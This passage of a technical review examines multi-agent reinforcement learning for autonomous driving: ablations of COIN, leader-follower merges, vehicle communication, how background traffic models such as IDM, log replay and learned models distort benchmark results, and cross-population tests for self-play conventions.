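Zhang and colleagues also credit the subtraction of $V^b$, but this is doubtful. COIN improves the policy by calculating which change in $a_i$ would raise the whole expression, and subtracting $V^b$ doesn't affect that calculation because $V^b$ doesn't contain $a_i$. The term could still help indirectly, for instance if training $V^b$ improves parts of the network that the global critic also uses. None of the paper's ablations (reruns with a component missing) removes only this term.

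The ablations support the design of the global critic. One component learns how each other car affects a given car's next observation and reward, and another weighs these influences across the whole scene. Success fell to 84.7% without the first component and to 81.9% without the second. With both removed, it fell to 67.6%, below the 72.7% of independent learners that used the same underlying algorithm, TD3, so a global critic can be worse than none if it doesn't distinguish which cars matter.

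The underlying algorithm also affects the comparison with CoPO, which builds on PPO instead of TD3. At the bottleneck, independent TD3 learners reached 87.9% without any coordination method, while CoPO reached 70.6%. The gap between COIN and the independent TD3 learners, 16 points at the intersection, is therefore a fairer estimate of what COIN's coordination adds.

Higher scores on "the MetaDrive intersection" may come from an easier test. *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) uses 8 vehicles instead of 30, and two of the four older methods it tests reach 96% to 98%, about the same as the paper's own two versions. COIN's score also falls as vehicles are added, from above 90% with fewer than 24 to 84% with 36. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) keeps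 the 30 vehicles and compares its method with CoPO, so its results are easier to compare with other 30-vehicle results.

### Leaders and followers in a merge

CoPO and COIN treat all cars alike, and the cars learn who goes first during training. A designer can also set the order in advance, as in a *Stackelberg game*, where a leader commits to an action and a follower sees it and responds.

Applying this to the two-driver game removes the stand-off. Driver B's best reply is always the opposite of what driver A does, so A, as the leader, gets a payoff of 1 for going and 0 for yielding. A therefore goes, which leaves only one equilibrium, in which the leader gets the higher payoff.

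Zheng and Gu (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Bilevel Optimization in Autonomous Driving*, train two cars this way for a merge. The leader is on the main road. The follower is on a side road that ends at an obstacle. Each car has five actions: change lanes to the left or right, speed up, slow down, or carry on. At each step the method works through all 25 combinations:

1. For each of the leader's actions, it finds the reply that is best for the follower.
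2. It rules out pairs of actions whose expected cost, mostly from collisions, exceeds a set limit.
3. From the remaining pairs, it picks the one with the highest expected reward for the leader.
4. The follower then takes its own best action within its own cost limit, given the leader's choice.

As the cars learn, they also train networks that estimate the expected rewards and costs. After training converged, the cars no longer collided, while an earlier leader-and-follower method still had about a 10% chance of a collision. In most runs, the leader accelerated and made room for the follower behind it.

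Both methods have a leader and a follower, so this comparison tests the effect of the cost limit, not of having a leader. A test at an intersection gives better evidence on whether having a leader helps, because it included methods that treat the cars as equals. The best of these, MACPO, earned almost the same reward as Zheng and Gu's method and was only slightly less safe.

With more than two cars, there has to be a rule for who leads whom. Zheng and Gu propose two extensions but test neither. All cars from one road could lead and all cars from the other could follow, but the leaders would still have to coordinate with one another. Or the cars could form a chain in which each one knows the choices of all those before it, so the tenth car in a double merge would need to know the actions of nine others. *TSC* (2026) instead has each car respond only to the neighbours that have priority over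 it at that moment.

A leader's plan works only if the follower accepts its role. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that one such method for dense traffic needs reliable models of how the follower will respond. In the on-ramp tests by Mustafa and colleagues, the planners that expected the other car to give way crashed most often. Testing two trained cars as leader and follower is therefore a poor guide to how either would merge with human drivers, who may think they are the leader.

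### Cars that communicate while driving

A follower needs a message to know the leader's choice before the leader moves. Cars that communicate can agree on an order instead of inferring it from each other's movement. For on-ramp merges, *Z-Merge* (Ibork, Won and Das, 2025) uses a roadside unit that sends the learning cars information about traffic in different zones of the road, beyond what they can observe themselves.

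Lifshits, Bilik and Katz (2026), in *Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, go further and use a central "master" to coordinate the vehicles. It receives every vehicle's position and speed and broadcasts the same four numbers to all the learning cars. Nobody defines what the numbers mean, and their use emerges in training. Once a second, each car chooses whether to speed up or slow down based only on its own position and speed and these four numbers.

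The master's reward is the lowest reward among the cars, so it can't increase its reward by sacrificing one car for the rest. When Lifshits and colleagues used the average instead, the success rate in testing was 80%.

In the main test, three learning cars share the junction with two that keep a constant speed. The system had no collisions in 100 episodes, while two methods without a master had 35 and 31. It got the cars across in 7.8 seconds on average, compared with 12.7 for the faster of the two. After training with three learning cars, it succeeded in 94% of episodes with five.

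These figures are weak evidence of how the system would compare with COIN, because they come from a simpler simulator, HighwayEnv, with 5 vehicles instead of 30, and from a single random seed. In another of the paper's experiments, which used a simpler training schedule, the same four-number design succeeded only 80% of the time.

To check that the cars use the broadcast, Lifshits and colleagues replaced its four numbers after training. The average reward per episode was 57 with the real broadcast, 26 with random numbers and −305 with zeros. A collision subtracts 300 points from a car's reward, so the random numbers can't have caused many extra crashes. The low reward with zeros may partly reflect that the cars had almost never received this input in training. The experiment shows that the cars depend on receiving a signal, but it shows less clearly that they depend on the signal's content.

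In *SIGN-MAPPO* (Fan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), connected cars each keep their own view of the traffic and share the junction with simulated human-driven cars, which make up half of the 90 vehicles. If the first car in a lane is connected, it chooses "stop" or "go" ten times a second and sends that intention to the others. Each car then checks the intentions it has received against fixed priority and conflict rules, and changes its "go" to "stop" if its path conflicts with that of a higher-priority car. Human drivers send nothing, so the system predicts their intentions from their recent movement.

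With the exchange of intentions, 97.5% of vehicles got through and 0.10% were in a collision, or about 4 vehicles over the 45 test episodes. Without it, 90.8% got through and 1.22% were in a collision, or about 49 vehicles. The fixed rules still overrode 20% to 25% of the cars' intentions by the end of training, so these results are partly due to the rules rather than the learned policy.

Losing half of the intention messages made little difference. A car keeps the last intention it received, and the next message is due a tenth of a second later. If the losses are random, the chance of missing five messages in a row is about 3%.

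## Choosing the background traffic

A left turn tests different things depending on what controls the oncoming cars. Cars replayed from a recording won't slow for the turning car unless the recorded drivers happened to slow at that moment, while cars that follow a braking formula will brake as soon as the turning car is in their lane. Designers have five main options: no background vehicles, vehicles at constant speed, vehicles that follow rules, log replay, and learned models that react.

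### Empty roads and constant speed

With no background vehicles, a single ego vehicle has nobody to negotiate with, so the test shows only whether it can steer, stay on the road and reach its goal. This is still a useful control, because a policy that leaves an empty road in 5% of runs will probably do so in traffic too, and those failures are not caused by other drivers. When several vehicles learn in the same scene, as in the half of the SMARTS trials without background traffic, they can still negotiate with one another.

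When background vehicles drive at constant speed, the agent also has to judge gaps in traffic. Xie and Liu (2026), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving*, compare four learning algorithms at a junction without signals. The ego vehicle drives straight across and picks one of nine accelerations every quarter of a second. Four other cars drive at constant speed, and the paths of one to four of them cross the ego vehicle's.

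Because everything in this scene is predictable, a designer can search for the best possible drive from each starting position. Xie and Liu found a crash-free drive from each of the 4,500 positions they searched, so all the scenes were solvable. In 20,000 test runs per algorithm, the learned policies crashed between 1 and 79 times. These numbers are low partly because Xie and Liu treat cars as points and count a collision only when two points come within half a metre of each other. Two real cars crossing at right angles can touch with their centres three metres apart.

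The setting also helped the winning algorithm, which evaluates each action by simulating the rest of the drive. When the other cars hold a constant speed, a single simulated drive gives the exact answer. If the other drivers might or might not yield, it would show only one of many possible outcomes, and the simulation would need a model of how people react. Constant-speed traffic is a fair test of whether a policy can judge a gap, but not of whether it can get another driver to open one, because the other cars don't respond when the agent edges forward.

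### The Intelligent Driver Model

The usual rule-following driver is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a car's acceleration $a$ from its speed $v$ and the gap $s$ to the vehicle ahead. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, a test system that rebuilds recorded drives as interactive 3D scenes, use this version:

$$a = a_{\max}\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right]$$

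$$s^* = s_0 + \max\left(0,\; vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{a_{\max}\,b}}\right)$$

Here $a_{\max}$ is the maximum acceleration and $v_0$ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road. The driver's desired gap $s^*$ is the sum of a minimum gap $s_0$, the distance covered during a time headway $T$, and an extra margin if the car is closing in on the vehicle ahead at speed $\Delta v$. The constant $b$ is the deceleration the driver finds comfortable.

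Take a follower in a merge who is driving at 10 m/s and would like to drive at 15. The minimum gap is 2 metres, the headway 1.5 seconds and the maximum acceleration 1.5 m/s². A car of equal speed cuts in 10 metres ahead. The closing speed is zero, so

$$s^* = 2 + 10 \times 1.5 = 17\ \text{m}$$

$$a = 1.5\left[1 - \left(\frac{10}{15}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{17}{10}\right)^2\right] = 1.5\,(1 - 0.198 - 2.89) \approx -3.1\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

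A moment earlier, with no vehicle ahead, the same car was accelerating at 1.2 m/s². Now it brakes firmly and drops back until the gap is about 19 metres.

The follower brakes much harder if the cut-in is more aggressive. If the car cutting in is doing 8 m/s instead of 10 and comfortable braking is 2 m/s², the follower brakes at 6.6 m/s². If the speeds are equal but the gap is only 5 metres, the formula gives 16 m/s², roughly twice what tyres can deliver on a dry road. A simulator with no limit on braking will apply that too, so the reckless cut-in ends without a crash.

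### How a policy learns to rely on obedient drivers

The formula also has no term for reaction time. Suppose a car cuts in 5 metres ahead of a follower while driving 3 m/s slower. A follower who reacts at once needs to brake at only 0.9 m/s² to avoid a collision. A person who takes 1.5 seconds to react uses up 4.5 of the 5 metres before braking and then needs 9 m/s², which is about the limit of the tyres.

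In training with IDM traffic, this cut-in never causes a crash and gains the policy some progress, so the reward reinforces it. The policy then tries smaller gaps, and training discourages only those where even instant braking can't prevent a crash. It learns to accept gaps far smaller than human drivers could safely handle.

In terms of the two-driver game, the policy has trained against an opponent who always yields, so going scored 1 in every meeting. If it then meets drivers who fail to yield in 1 of 20 meetings, going averages −4.05 and yielding −0.95, but the policy still goes. This problem doesn't show up in its training score. A designer can test for it by giving some of the simulated drivers a reaction delay, or capping their braking at 3 m/s², and rerunning the finished policy. A sharp rise in crashes means that the policy relied on other drivers yielding.

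Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *When Planners Meet Reality* that IDM traffic inflates planners' scores. They replaced the IDM cars in nuPlan with *SMART*, a learned traffic model unrelated to the SMARTS simulator, and tested 14 ways of driving the ego vehicle. Most scores fell. The scores for time to collision, progress, comfort and at-fault crashes worsened most, and all of these depend on how other drivers behave. The scores for staying on the road and keeping to the speed limit changed little.

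Showing that a policy has *learned* to exploit IDM is harder. The obvious candidate is the planner from *CaRL* (2025), which was trained by reinforcement learning in nuPlan's simulator with IDM traffic. In lane changes in dense traffic, its score fell from 66 with IDM cars to 29 with SMART cars. But GC-PGP, a planner trained to imitate recordings, fell from 61 to 0 in the same scenes, so training against IDM can't be the whole explanation. There were also only ten of these scenes, and on the much larger Val14 set, the CaRL planner lost just three points and came first with SMART traffic.

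### Crossing and oncoming cars

IDM describes how one car follows another. The formula has no term for a vehicle approaching from the side, so an oncoming car ignores a turning car until it enters the oncoming car's lane. IDM then treats the turning car as the vehicle ahead, and the oncoming car brakes for it. As a result, the simulated driver yields too little before the conflict begins, then too readily, and never negotiates with the turning car.

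An IDM car also doesn't respond to a neighbour that is signalling or drifting over from the next lane, and then brakes hard when the neighbour moves in. When Hagedorn and colleagues used IDM to drive the ego vehicle as well, neither it nor the traffic responded to cars in adjacent lanes, and vehicles seemed to appear suddenly. Switching the traffic to SMART raised the IDM planner's score by up to 12% in some types of scene, so IDM traffic can also make a planner look worse than it is.

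IDM traffic also falls short in steering. nuPlan's IDM cars follow the centre line of their lane (*Towards learning-based planning*, 2024). *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows a junction where this takes an IDM car straight into the ego vehicle's path, while a learned driver shifts its turn slightly to avoid the conflict. At the same junction, another IDM car forces its way through every time, whereas the learned driver yields.

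Simulators usually supplement IDM with separate rules for right of way and gap acceptance. A junction score obtained "with IDM traffic" therefore depends heavily on those rules, and a reader needs to know what they were.

On a narrow street, the formula produces a deadlock if a designer treats each of two oncoming cars as the vehicle ahead of the other. If both cars are travelling at 8 m/s, with the settings from the merge example, they start to brake when they are about 53 metres apart and creep to within 2 metres of each other. At that gap and zero speed, the formula gives zero acceleration, so neither car moves again. It doesn't let a driver reverse or pull in behind a parked van.

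### SUMO's settings and SMARTS's bubbles

SUMO, the open-source traffic simulator that supplies the background traffic in SMARTS, has settings that make rule-following drivers less uniform. Its *impatience* setting, a number from 0 to 1, determines how much a driver will impede traffic that has priority. At 0, the driver enters a junction only through gaps that force nobody to slow down. At 1, the driver takes any gap in which the others can avoid a crash by braking as hard as possible. Values in between shift the limit proportionally from the first rule to the second.

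Impatience also grows while a driver waits, and the designer sets how long it takes to reach 1. If that time is 180 seconds, a driver who starts at 0 reaches 0.5 after 90 seconds, but only 0.08 by the end of a 15-second episode. Growth will hardly matter in short tests, so their designers should vary the starting value.

For merges, the *lcCooperative* setting controls how willingly a driver changes lanes to make room for others, again from 0 to 1. Another setting, *lcAssertive*, divides the gap a driver requires before changing lanes, so a driver with a value of 2 accepts half the usual gap. If each vehicle gets its own random values, the ego vehicle has to work out from a car's movement what sort of driver it has. But the drivers still decide largely by comparing gaps and arrival times, so they won't treat a car edging forward as a bid for the gap.

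SMARTS has a way to bring in better drivers only where they matter, which Zhou and colleagues call a *bubble*:

1. The designer marks a zone around a conflict, such as the middle of a junction, or attaches the zone to a moving vehicle.
2. SUMO drives all background traffic outside the zone.
3. When a background car enters, a richer driver model takes control of it. This can be a learned policy or a more elaborate hand-written one.
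4. When the car leaves, SUMO takes it back.

Running the driver model only in a bubble around the ego vehicle saves computation, since a city may have thousands of cars and only a handful are near the ego vehicle. The bubble has to be large enough to include the approach. A car at 16 m/s covers 48 metres in three seconds, so a bubble with a radius of 20 metres would hand over control after the drivers should already have begun to signal their intentions by slowing down or keeping their speed. How well the bubble works also depends on the driver model inside it.

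### Log replay

In log replay, every background vehicle follows its recorded path at its recorded speed. The traffic is realistic as long as the ego vehicle does roughly what the recorded driver did, but if it does something else, the other cars still behave as if the recorded driver were there.

In a replay, the outcome of every negotiation is fixed in advance. If an oncoming driver slowed in the fourth second to let the recorded car turn, the oncoming car will slow at that same moment in the replay, whatever the ego vehicle does. A policy that goes a second too early may crash, and one that waits gets the gap without doing anything to obtain it. The test therefore measures how closely the policy's timing matches the recorded driver's.

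AETHER shows how much this distorts crash rates. Li and colleagues ran four driving systems that use camera images through 55 recorded scenes. Each system drove each scene three times from slightly different starting states, for up to 12 seconds. With log replay, 39% to 47% of the episodes ended in a crash, depending on the system.

Most of these crashes weren't the driving system's fault. In 98% of the not-at-fault collisions with vehicles, a replayed car drove into the ego vehicle from behind. The ego vehicle had braked hard just before only 6% of them. Usually it had driven a little slower than the person in the recording. If a replayed car is 15 metres behind and travelling at 10 m/s while the ego vehicle travels at 8 m/s, it hits the ego vehicle after 7.5 seconds.

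Li and colleagues then repeated the episodes with reactive traffic. Each vehicle follows its recorded path and timing until something blocks it, then brakes according to IDM and afterwards catches up with its recording. The table compares the 656 episodes they ran both ways.

| Episodes with a crash | Log replay | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle not at fault | 195 | 9 |
| Ego vehicle at fault | 113 | 139 |

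At-fault crashes rose by four percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to +10, so the rise may be due to chance. The claim in the paper's abstract that replay under-counts the collisions the ego vehicle causes is therefore too strong. The four systems ranked the same in both settings, though Li and colleagues note that neighbouring systems were too close to separate.

The fall from 195 to 9 shows that replay is a poor way to count crashes, but 9 may not be realistic either. An IDM follower brakes without delay, so it would also prevent rear-end crashes that a distracted person would cause. Li and colleagues haven't compared their traffic with real driving, and its vehicles never change lanes. The definition of fault also matters, because the ego vehicle is never at fault if it is standing still or if a faster car hits it from behind. A policy that merges too slowly therefore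 isn't blamed for the rear-end crashes that result.

The number of cars can matter as much as their behaviour. When Li and colleagues replaced their reactive traffic with three IDM cars, about half of the episodes switched between crash and no crash, compared with 5% to 6% when they repeated a run unchanged. The score of one system, UniAD, rose from 0.44 to 0.59. The replacement changed both the number of cars and their behaviour, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

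Simulators often replay recorded pedestrians even when the simulated cars react. nuPlan's designers left pedestrians and cyclists unreactive because their behaviour is "often uncooperative and thus hard to model". This is a serious omission for an unprotected left turn, because the car reaches the pedestrian crossing right after it passes through the gap in traffic. AETHER models when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. The probability depends on the gap to the nearest approaching car, how long the pedestrian has waited, whether there is a marked crossing, and whether the car is yielding. A yielding car makes stepping out about seven times as likely at any moment. Li and colleagues had to set that figure by hand, because drivers were yielding in only 1.2% of the recorded moments. The comparison of replay and reactive traffic used replayed pedestrians.

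### Learned reactive traffic

A learned traffic model learns driving behaviour from recordings but responds to what the ego vehicle is doing now. SMART works much like a language model. It divides driving into half-second pieces of movement, chosen from a vocabulary of 1,024, and predicts each vehicle's next piece from the map and the last second of traffic. Hagedorn and colleagues trained it on 150,000 nuPlan scenes, which took four days on a single graphics processor. During a test, it makes new predictions every half second from the current scene, including the ego vehicle's latest movements.

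SMART reproduces recorded traffic much better than IDM does. Over eight seconds, its cars were on average 0.75 metres from where the real cars had been, against 9.6 metres for IDM. But Hagedorn and colleagues always choose SMART's most likely next movement to make results repeatable. If nine out of ten drivers would yield in some situation, every SMART driver will yield there, so the test leaves out the drivers who wouldn't yield, who matter most for safety.

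Peng and colleagues' nuPlan-R uses a *diffusion model*, which starts from random trajectories and refines them step by step until they look like real ones. Only the vehicles most relevant to the ego vehicle react, and the rest replay their recordings. It is similar to a bubble around the ego vehicle, except that a score decides who is in it:

$$\mathcal{I}_i = w_d\, e^{-d_i/d_{\text{thresh}}} + w_v\,\frac{|v_{i,\text{rel}}|}{\max |v_{\text{rel}}|} + w_h\,(1 - |\cos \Delta\theta_i|)$$

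The three terms reward closeness, a difference in speed and a difference in heading. A car crossing at a right angle gets the maximum score for heading. In a double merge, the car alongside has the same heading and nearly the same speed, so it scores only for closeness. If the designer allows few reactive vehicles, a crossing car further away could take its place. An oncoming car on a narrow street scores nothing for heading either, because the cosine of 180° is −1, but it scores well for speed.

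Learned traffic models can also react unrealistically. In *Making the World React Realistically*, Hu, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared several of them with recordings in 288 difficult scenes. The existing systems mostly began to react at about the right time but with the wrong force. In World Engine, the median peak acceleration or braking was 4.7 m/s², against 2.3 for the recorded drivers. In RealEngine, 73% of the reactions were braking, compared with 46% in the recordings. A policy trained among simulated drivers that brake too readily can learn to exploit them, just as it would exploit IDM.

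Hu and colleagues reduced this over-braking by training their simulated drivers further while a real driving system controlled the ego vehicle, which lowered the share of braking from 66% to 50%. Their background cars still collided in 9.7% of cases, compared with 3.5% in the recordings (where overlapping position estimates count as collisions), so simulating realistic reactions in hard scenes remains an unsolved problem.

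For a system that drives from camera images, the lights on other cars are part of the traffic model. They are among the few explicit signals that drivers give each other. When Hu and colleagues added working brake lights and turn signals, the path of the driving system Alpamayo 1.5 changed by more than 10 centimetres in 24% of the scenes.

### Whether the ranking of planners changes

AETHER's ranking held when reactive cars replaced the recordings. nuPlan-R instead replaces IDM traffic with learned traffic, and whether the ranking holds depends on the scenes. Peng and colleagues tested eight planners. On Test14-Random, a set of ordinary scenes, all eight kept their order, although the best rule-based planner's lead over the best learned one shrank from 8.4 points to 2.2. On Test14-Hard, however, Diffusion Planner, which imitates human drivers, rose from third to first, and PlanTF, another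 imitator, rose from fifth to second. PDM-Hybrid and PDM-Closed, which had led under IDM, dropped to third and fourth.

Peng and colleagues conclude that IDM traffic had inflated the scores of the rule-based planners and that nuPlan-R is fairer. The results with SMART cast doubt on this conclusion. The table shows scores out of 100 on Test14-Hard. The log-replay scores come from Distelzweig and colleagues, who tested the same planners when they introduced their own game-based planner. The SMART scores come from Hagedorn and colleagues, and the other two columns come from Peng and colleagues.

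| What drives the ego vehicle | Log replay | IDM | SMART | nuPlan-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid (rules plus learning) | 66 | 76 | 72 | 67 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 65 | 75 | 74 | 67 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 76 | 69 | 63 | 76 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 70 | 60 | 58 | 73 |
| The recorded human drive | – | 69 | 64 | 86 |

The planners rank differently under the two learned traffic models. The rule-based planner beats Diffusion Planner by 11 points with SMART but loses to it by 8 with nuPlan-R. The nuPlan-R scores look much more like the log-replay scores, and the four planners finish in the same order in both columns.

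One explanation is that nuPlan-R stays close to the recordings because most of its vehicles still replay them. That would suit planners trained to imitate those recordings. *CaRL* reports that such planners do reasonably well in replayed traffic, which they know from training, but have trouble when the traffic reacts. The last row fits this explanation, because its ego vehicle repeats what the human driver did, and that works best if the other vehicles also repeat their recorded motion.

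The other explanation is that nuPlan-R is more realistic, in which case it should resemble recorded traffic. Its distribution of times to collision is indeed much closer to the recorded one than IDM's. Rerunning the benchmark with more reactive vehicles would help decide between the two explanations. If the imitating planners keep their lead, the replayed cars probably aren't the reason for it. Until someone does this, a change of ranking under one learned traffic model is weak evidence about which planner handles people better.

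The choice of background traffic affects results more in lane changes than in ordinary driving. The game-based planner by Distelzweig and colleagues builds on a simpler planner, SPDM, which assumes that other cars will keep their speed. In 30 lane-change scenes with IDM cars, SPDM scored 84 and the basic version of the game-based planner scored 81. With SMART cars, SPDM scored 63 and the game-based planner 70. Reasoning about other drivers' reactions helped only when those drivers reacted somewhat like people, because a planner that expects human reactions mispredicts IDM cars.

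Realistic traffic can also make a scene too hard to be useful for comparing planners. In the ten densest of these lane-change scenes, Hagedorn and colleagues found that cars controlled by SMART often left no room to change lanes. IDM got the highest score, 53, when it drove the ego vehicle, because it can only follow its lane and so never attempted the manoeuvre.

### Matching the traffic to the purpose of the test

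No traffic setting suits every test, and one that needs few resources is often enough. The table gives a starting point for each purpose. These recommendations are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Purpose of the test | Background traffic | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Check steering, route-following and arrival | None | Subtract these failures before blaming other drivers |
| Test whether a policy can judge a gap | Constant speed, with varied gaps | Use the real outlines of the cars to detect collisions |
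| Train a policy cheaply on following and simple merges | IDM or SUMO, with settings that vary by driver | Repeat the final test with delayed reactions and limited braking |
| Test perception, or the first few seconds of a plan | Log replay | Report rear-end crashes into the ego vehicle separately |
| Count crashes over a longer drive | Replay that brakes when blocked, as in AETHER | Don't treat the absence of rear-end crashes as realistic |
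| Test negotiation at a junction or double merge | Learned reactive traffic, at least near the conflict | Make sure that the car alongside is among those that react |
| Test lane sharing with oncoming cars | Learned or purpose-built drivers that can wait, pull in and reverse | Check for deadlocks that the traffic model itself causes |
| Rank planners for interactive driving | IDM and two different learned models | Report every ranking, and treat a lead that appears in only one as unproven |

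## Testing against drivers the policy has not met

In all the traffic settings described so far, the designer chooses the other drivers. In self-play, they come from the training process, and a policy trained only with copies of itself can learn habits that work only with those copies.

### How a private convention arises

Self-play can settle by chance on any workable rule for who goes first, and a reward for arriving without a crash doesn't favour the rule people use. Cornelisse and colleagues warn that a policy trained with such a reward may learn to reach its destination in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

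In a two-player game like chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain result against any opponent, including one the program has never met. An equilibrium strategy for driving has no such guarantee. In the two-driver game, "always go" is part of an equilibrium and scores 1 against a driver who yields, but −100 against another driver who always goes. As *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* points out, most of self-play's successes come from games like chess, so they are weak evidence that self-play will produce good drivers.

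A *cross-population test* can reveal a private convention:

1. Train two or more populations of drivers separately, with different random seeds and preferably also different rewards or algorithms.
2. Stop all learning.
3. Put one car from each population among cars from every other population, and also among its own kind, using the same scenes each time.
4. Tabulate the success rates and compare the diagonal (own kind) with the rest.

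The table shows what this might look like for a double merge. **All the numbers are invented.** Cars compete for the same gap in 60% of episodes, and the other 40% of episodes always succeed.

| Ego vehicle from | Among A | Among B | Among C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the car from the left-hand road goes first | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| B: the car from the right-hand road goes first | 40% | 100% | 70% |
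| C: the car that is further ahead goes first | 70% | 70% | 100% |

A and B disagree every time they compete. If the ego vehicle comes from either road equally often, half of these failures are crashes because both cars go, and half are stand-offs because both wait. C's rule agrees with A's half the time and with B's half the time. A designer who tested each population only against itself would find no failures in any of the three.

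If a policy does badly in one column of a real table, the traffic there may be hard for every policy, so it helps to check how others did in the same column. Good results off the diagonal can also mislead. Populations that share code may settle on the same convention, for instance because their networks receive the cars in the same order, but human drivers may use a different one.

### A growing pool of opponents

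An early table of this kind dates from 2019. Tang, in *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play*, trained cars for a double merge modelled on a satellite image of a real road. The policy controlled steering, acceleration and turn signals, and learned in three stages:

- **Stage 1.** All the other cars follow rules, using a car-following formula and gap acceptance.
- **Stage 2.** About 30% of the cars follow rules, 30% use the finished stage 1 policy and 40% use the policy in training.
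- **Stage 3.** The shares are 10% rules, 20% stage 1, 30% stage 2 and 40% the policy in training.

An *opponent pool* keeps older policies in the traffic, so the learner can't adapt only to current copies of itself. The table shows the share of 250 test runs in which the car reached its exit.

| Driver | Rule-based traffic | Half rules, half stage 1 | Stage 2 mix | Stage 3 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
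| Rule-based | 62.8% | – | – | – |
| After stage 1 | 94.8% | 77.2% | – | – |
| After stage 2 | 96.0% | 91.2% | 95.2% | – |
| After stage 3 | 93.2% | 94.8% | 95.2% | 98.2% |

Tang summarizes this as an improvement from 63% to over 98%, but the two figures come from different traffic. The rule-based drivers scored 63% among other rule-based drivers, while the final policy scored 98.2% in the mix of traffic it trained in. In rule-based traffic, nearly all of the improvement came in stage 1, before any self-play, and the final policy did no better than the stage 1 policy.

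The second column gives better evidence for the pool. When learned drivers made up half of the traffic, the stage 1 policy's success rate fell from 94.8% to 77.2% and its collision rate rose from 4.0% to 12.4%. The later policies mostly closed that gap. But they had trained with both kinds of driver in that column, so the result shows only that a pool prepares a policy for the drivers in it. None of the columns tests the later policies against a type of driver they had never met.

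### One policy with many driving styles

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues get varied drivers from a single network instead of keeping old policies. In Gigaflow, up to 150 road users share a map, and each gets its own random weights for rewards and penalties, such as those for collisions, red lights and leaving the lane centre. As a result, some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. The same network also controls trucks, bicycles and pedestrians. Each road user observes its own weights but not anyone else's, so it can't assume the others share its priorities.

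The best-known result is that the trained cars drove over 3 million km, or 17.5 years, between incidents. In that test, the same network drove every car, and all of them were set to prioritise safety.

The transfer results are more informative about unfamiliar drivers. Without further training, the policy beat the best specialised systems of the time on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks. In nuPlan it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute nine of them to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to pedestrians who didn't react, and two to other cars running red lights. In Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo recordings, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes (0.4%), and the researchers judged only five to be avoidable and the policy's fault.

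The paper describes this as driving "amidst human drivers", which is too strong. The other cars follow rules in CARLA and are controlled by variants of IDM in nuPlan and Waymax. In Waymax they follow paths that people drove, but IDM sets their speed. The policy had never trained with these drivers, so this is still a cross-population result, but it doesn't show whether the policy can negotiate with people.

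A set of scripted encounters tests negotiation more directly. In one, the policy turns left if an oncoming car yields and waits if the car keeps its speed, so at least in this encounter it responds to the other driver rather than following a fixed order. The encounters are illustrations, though, and have no reported success rates.

### Eight kinds of traffic in one benchmark

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig and colleagues test whether self-play drivers cope with unfamiliar traffic. Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, puts one ego vehicle into each scene and lets one of eight kinds of traffic control the other cars:

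- **Self-play.** Cars trained with copies of themselves on a simple reward for reaching the goal without a crash or leaving the road.
- **IDM.** Cars that follow the formula along the centre of their lane.
- **SMART.** The learned traffic model, trained to imitate human drivers.
- **Log replay.** Cars that repeat their recorded drive.
- **Aggressive, normal and cautious.** Three styles from one self-play network with adjustable reward weights, as in Gigaflow.
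- **Mixed.** All three of those styles in the same scene.

The three styles come from ten settings that the network receives as input. The aggressive driver has a speed limit of 45 m/s and a base collision penalty of 0.3, and is penalized for closing in on the car ahead only when it is less than 1 second from hitting it. The cautious driver's values are 10 m/s, 3.0 and 8 seconds, and the normal driver's are 20 m/s, 3.0 and 3 seconds.

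Distelzweig and colleagues changed the settings one at a time to check that they worked. Halving the normal driver's speed limit lowered its average speed by 2.2 m/s, and cutting its collision penalty to a tenth raised its at-fault crash rate from 3.7% to 4.9%. The setting for staying aligned with the lane had almost no effect.

The table compares three ways of driving the ego vehicle on the 1,000 scenes of Interactive1k: the self-play policy, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed, and a hybrid of the two. "Crash" is the share of scenes in which the ego vehicle was at fault in a collision, and "goal" is the share in which it reached its goal.

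| Other cars | Self-play: crash | Self-play: goal | PDM-Closed: crash | PDM-Closed: goal | Hybrid: crash | Hybrid: goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.5% | 97% | 0.9% | 31% | 0.3% | 95% |
| IDM | 4.0% | 80% | 1.7% | 25% | 0.8% | 77% |
| SMART | 4.6% | 82% | 1.0% | 31% | 2.3% | 84% |
| Log replay | 21.2% | 64% | 3.1% | 21% | 11.5% | 70% |
| Aggressive | 3.6% | 79% | 3.4% | 21% | 1.9% | 74% |
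| Normal | 5.0% | 74% | 4.4% | 14% | 2.8% | 67% |
| Cautious | 5.1% | 70% | 6.9% | 9% | 3.6% | 60% |
| Mixed | 5.0% | 73% | 5.8% | 13% | 2.6% | 65% |

The self-play driver caused 5 crashes in 1,000 scenes among other self-play drivers, and between 36 and 51 among other kinds of drivers that react. That difference is too large to be chance. The figures appear to come from one training run, which scored slightly above the average of three. The 212 crashes in log replay are harder to interpret because replayed cars can't react.

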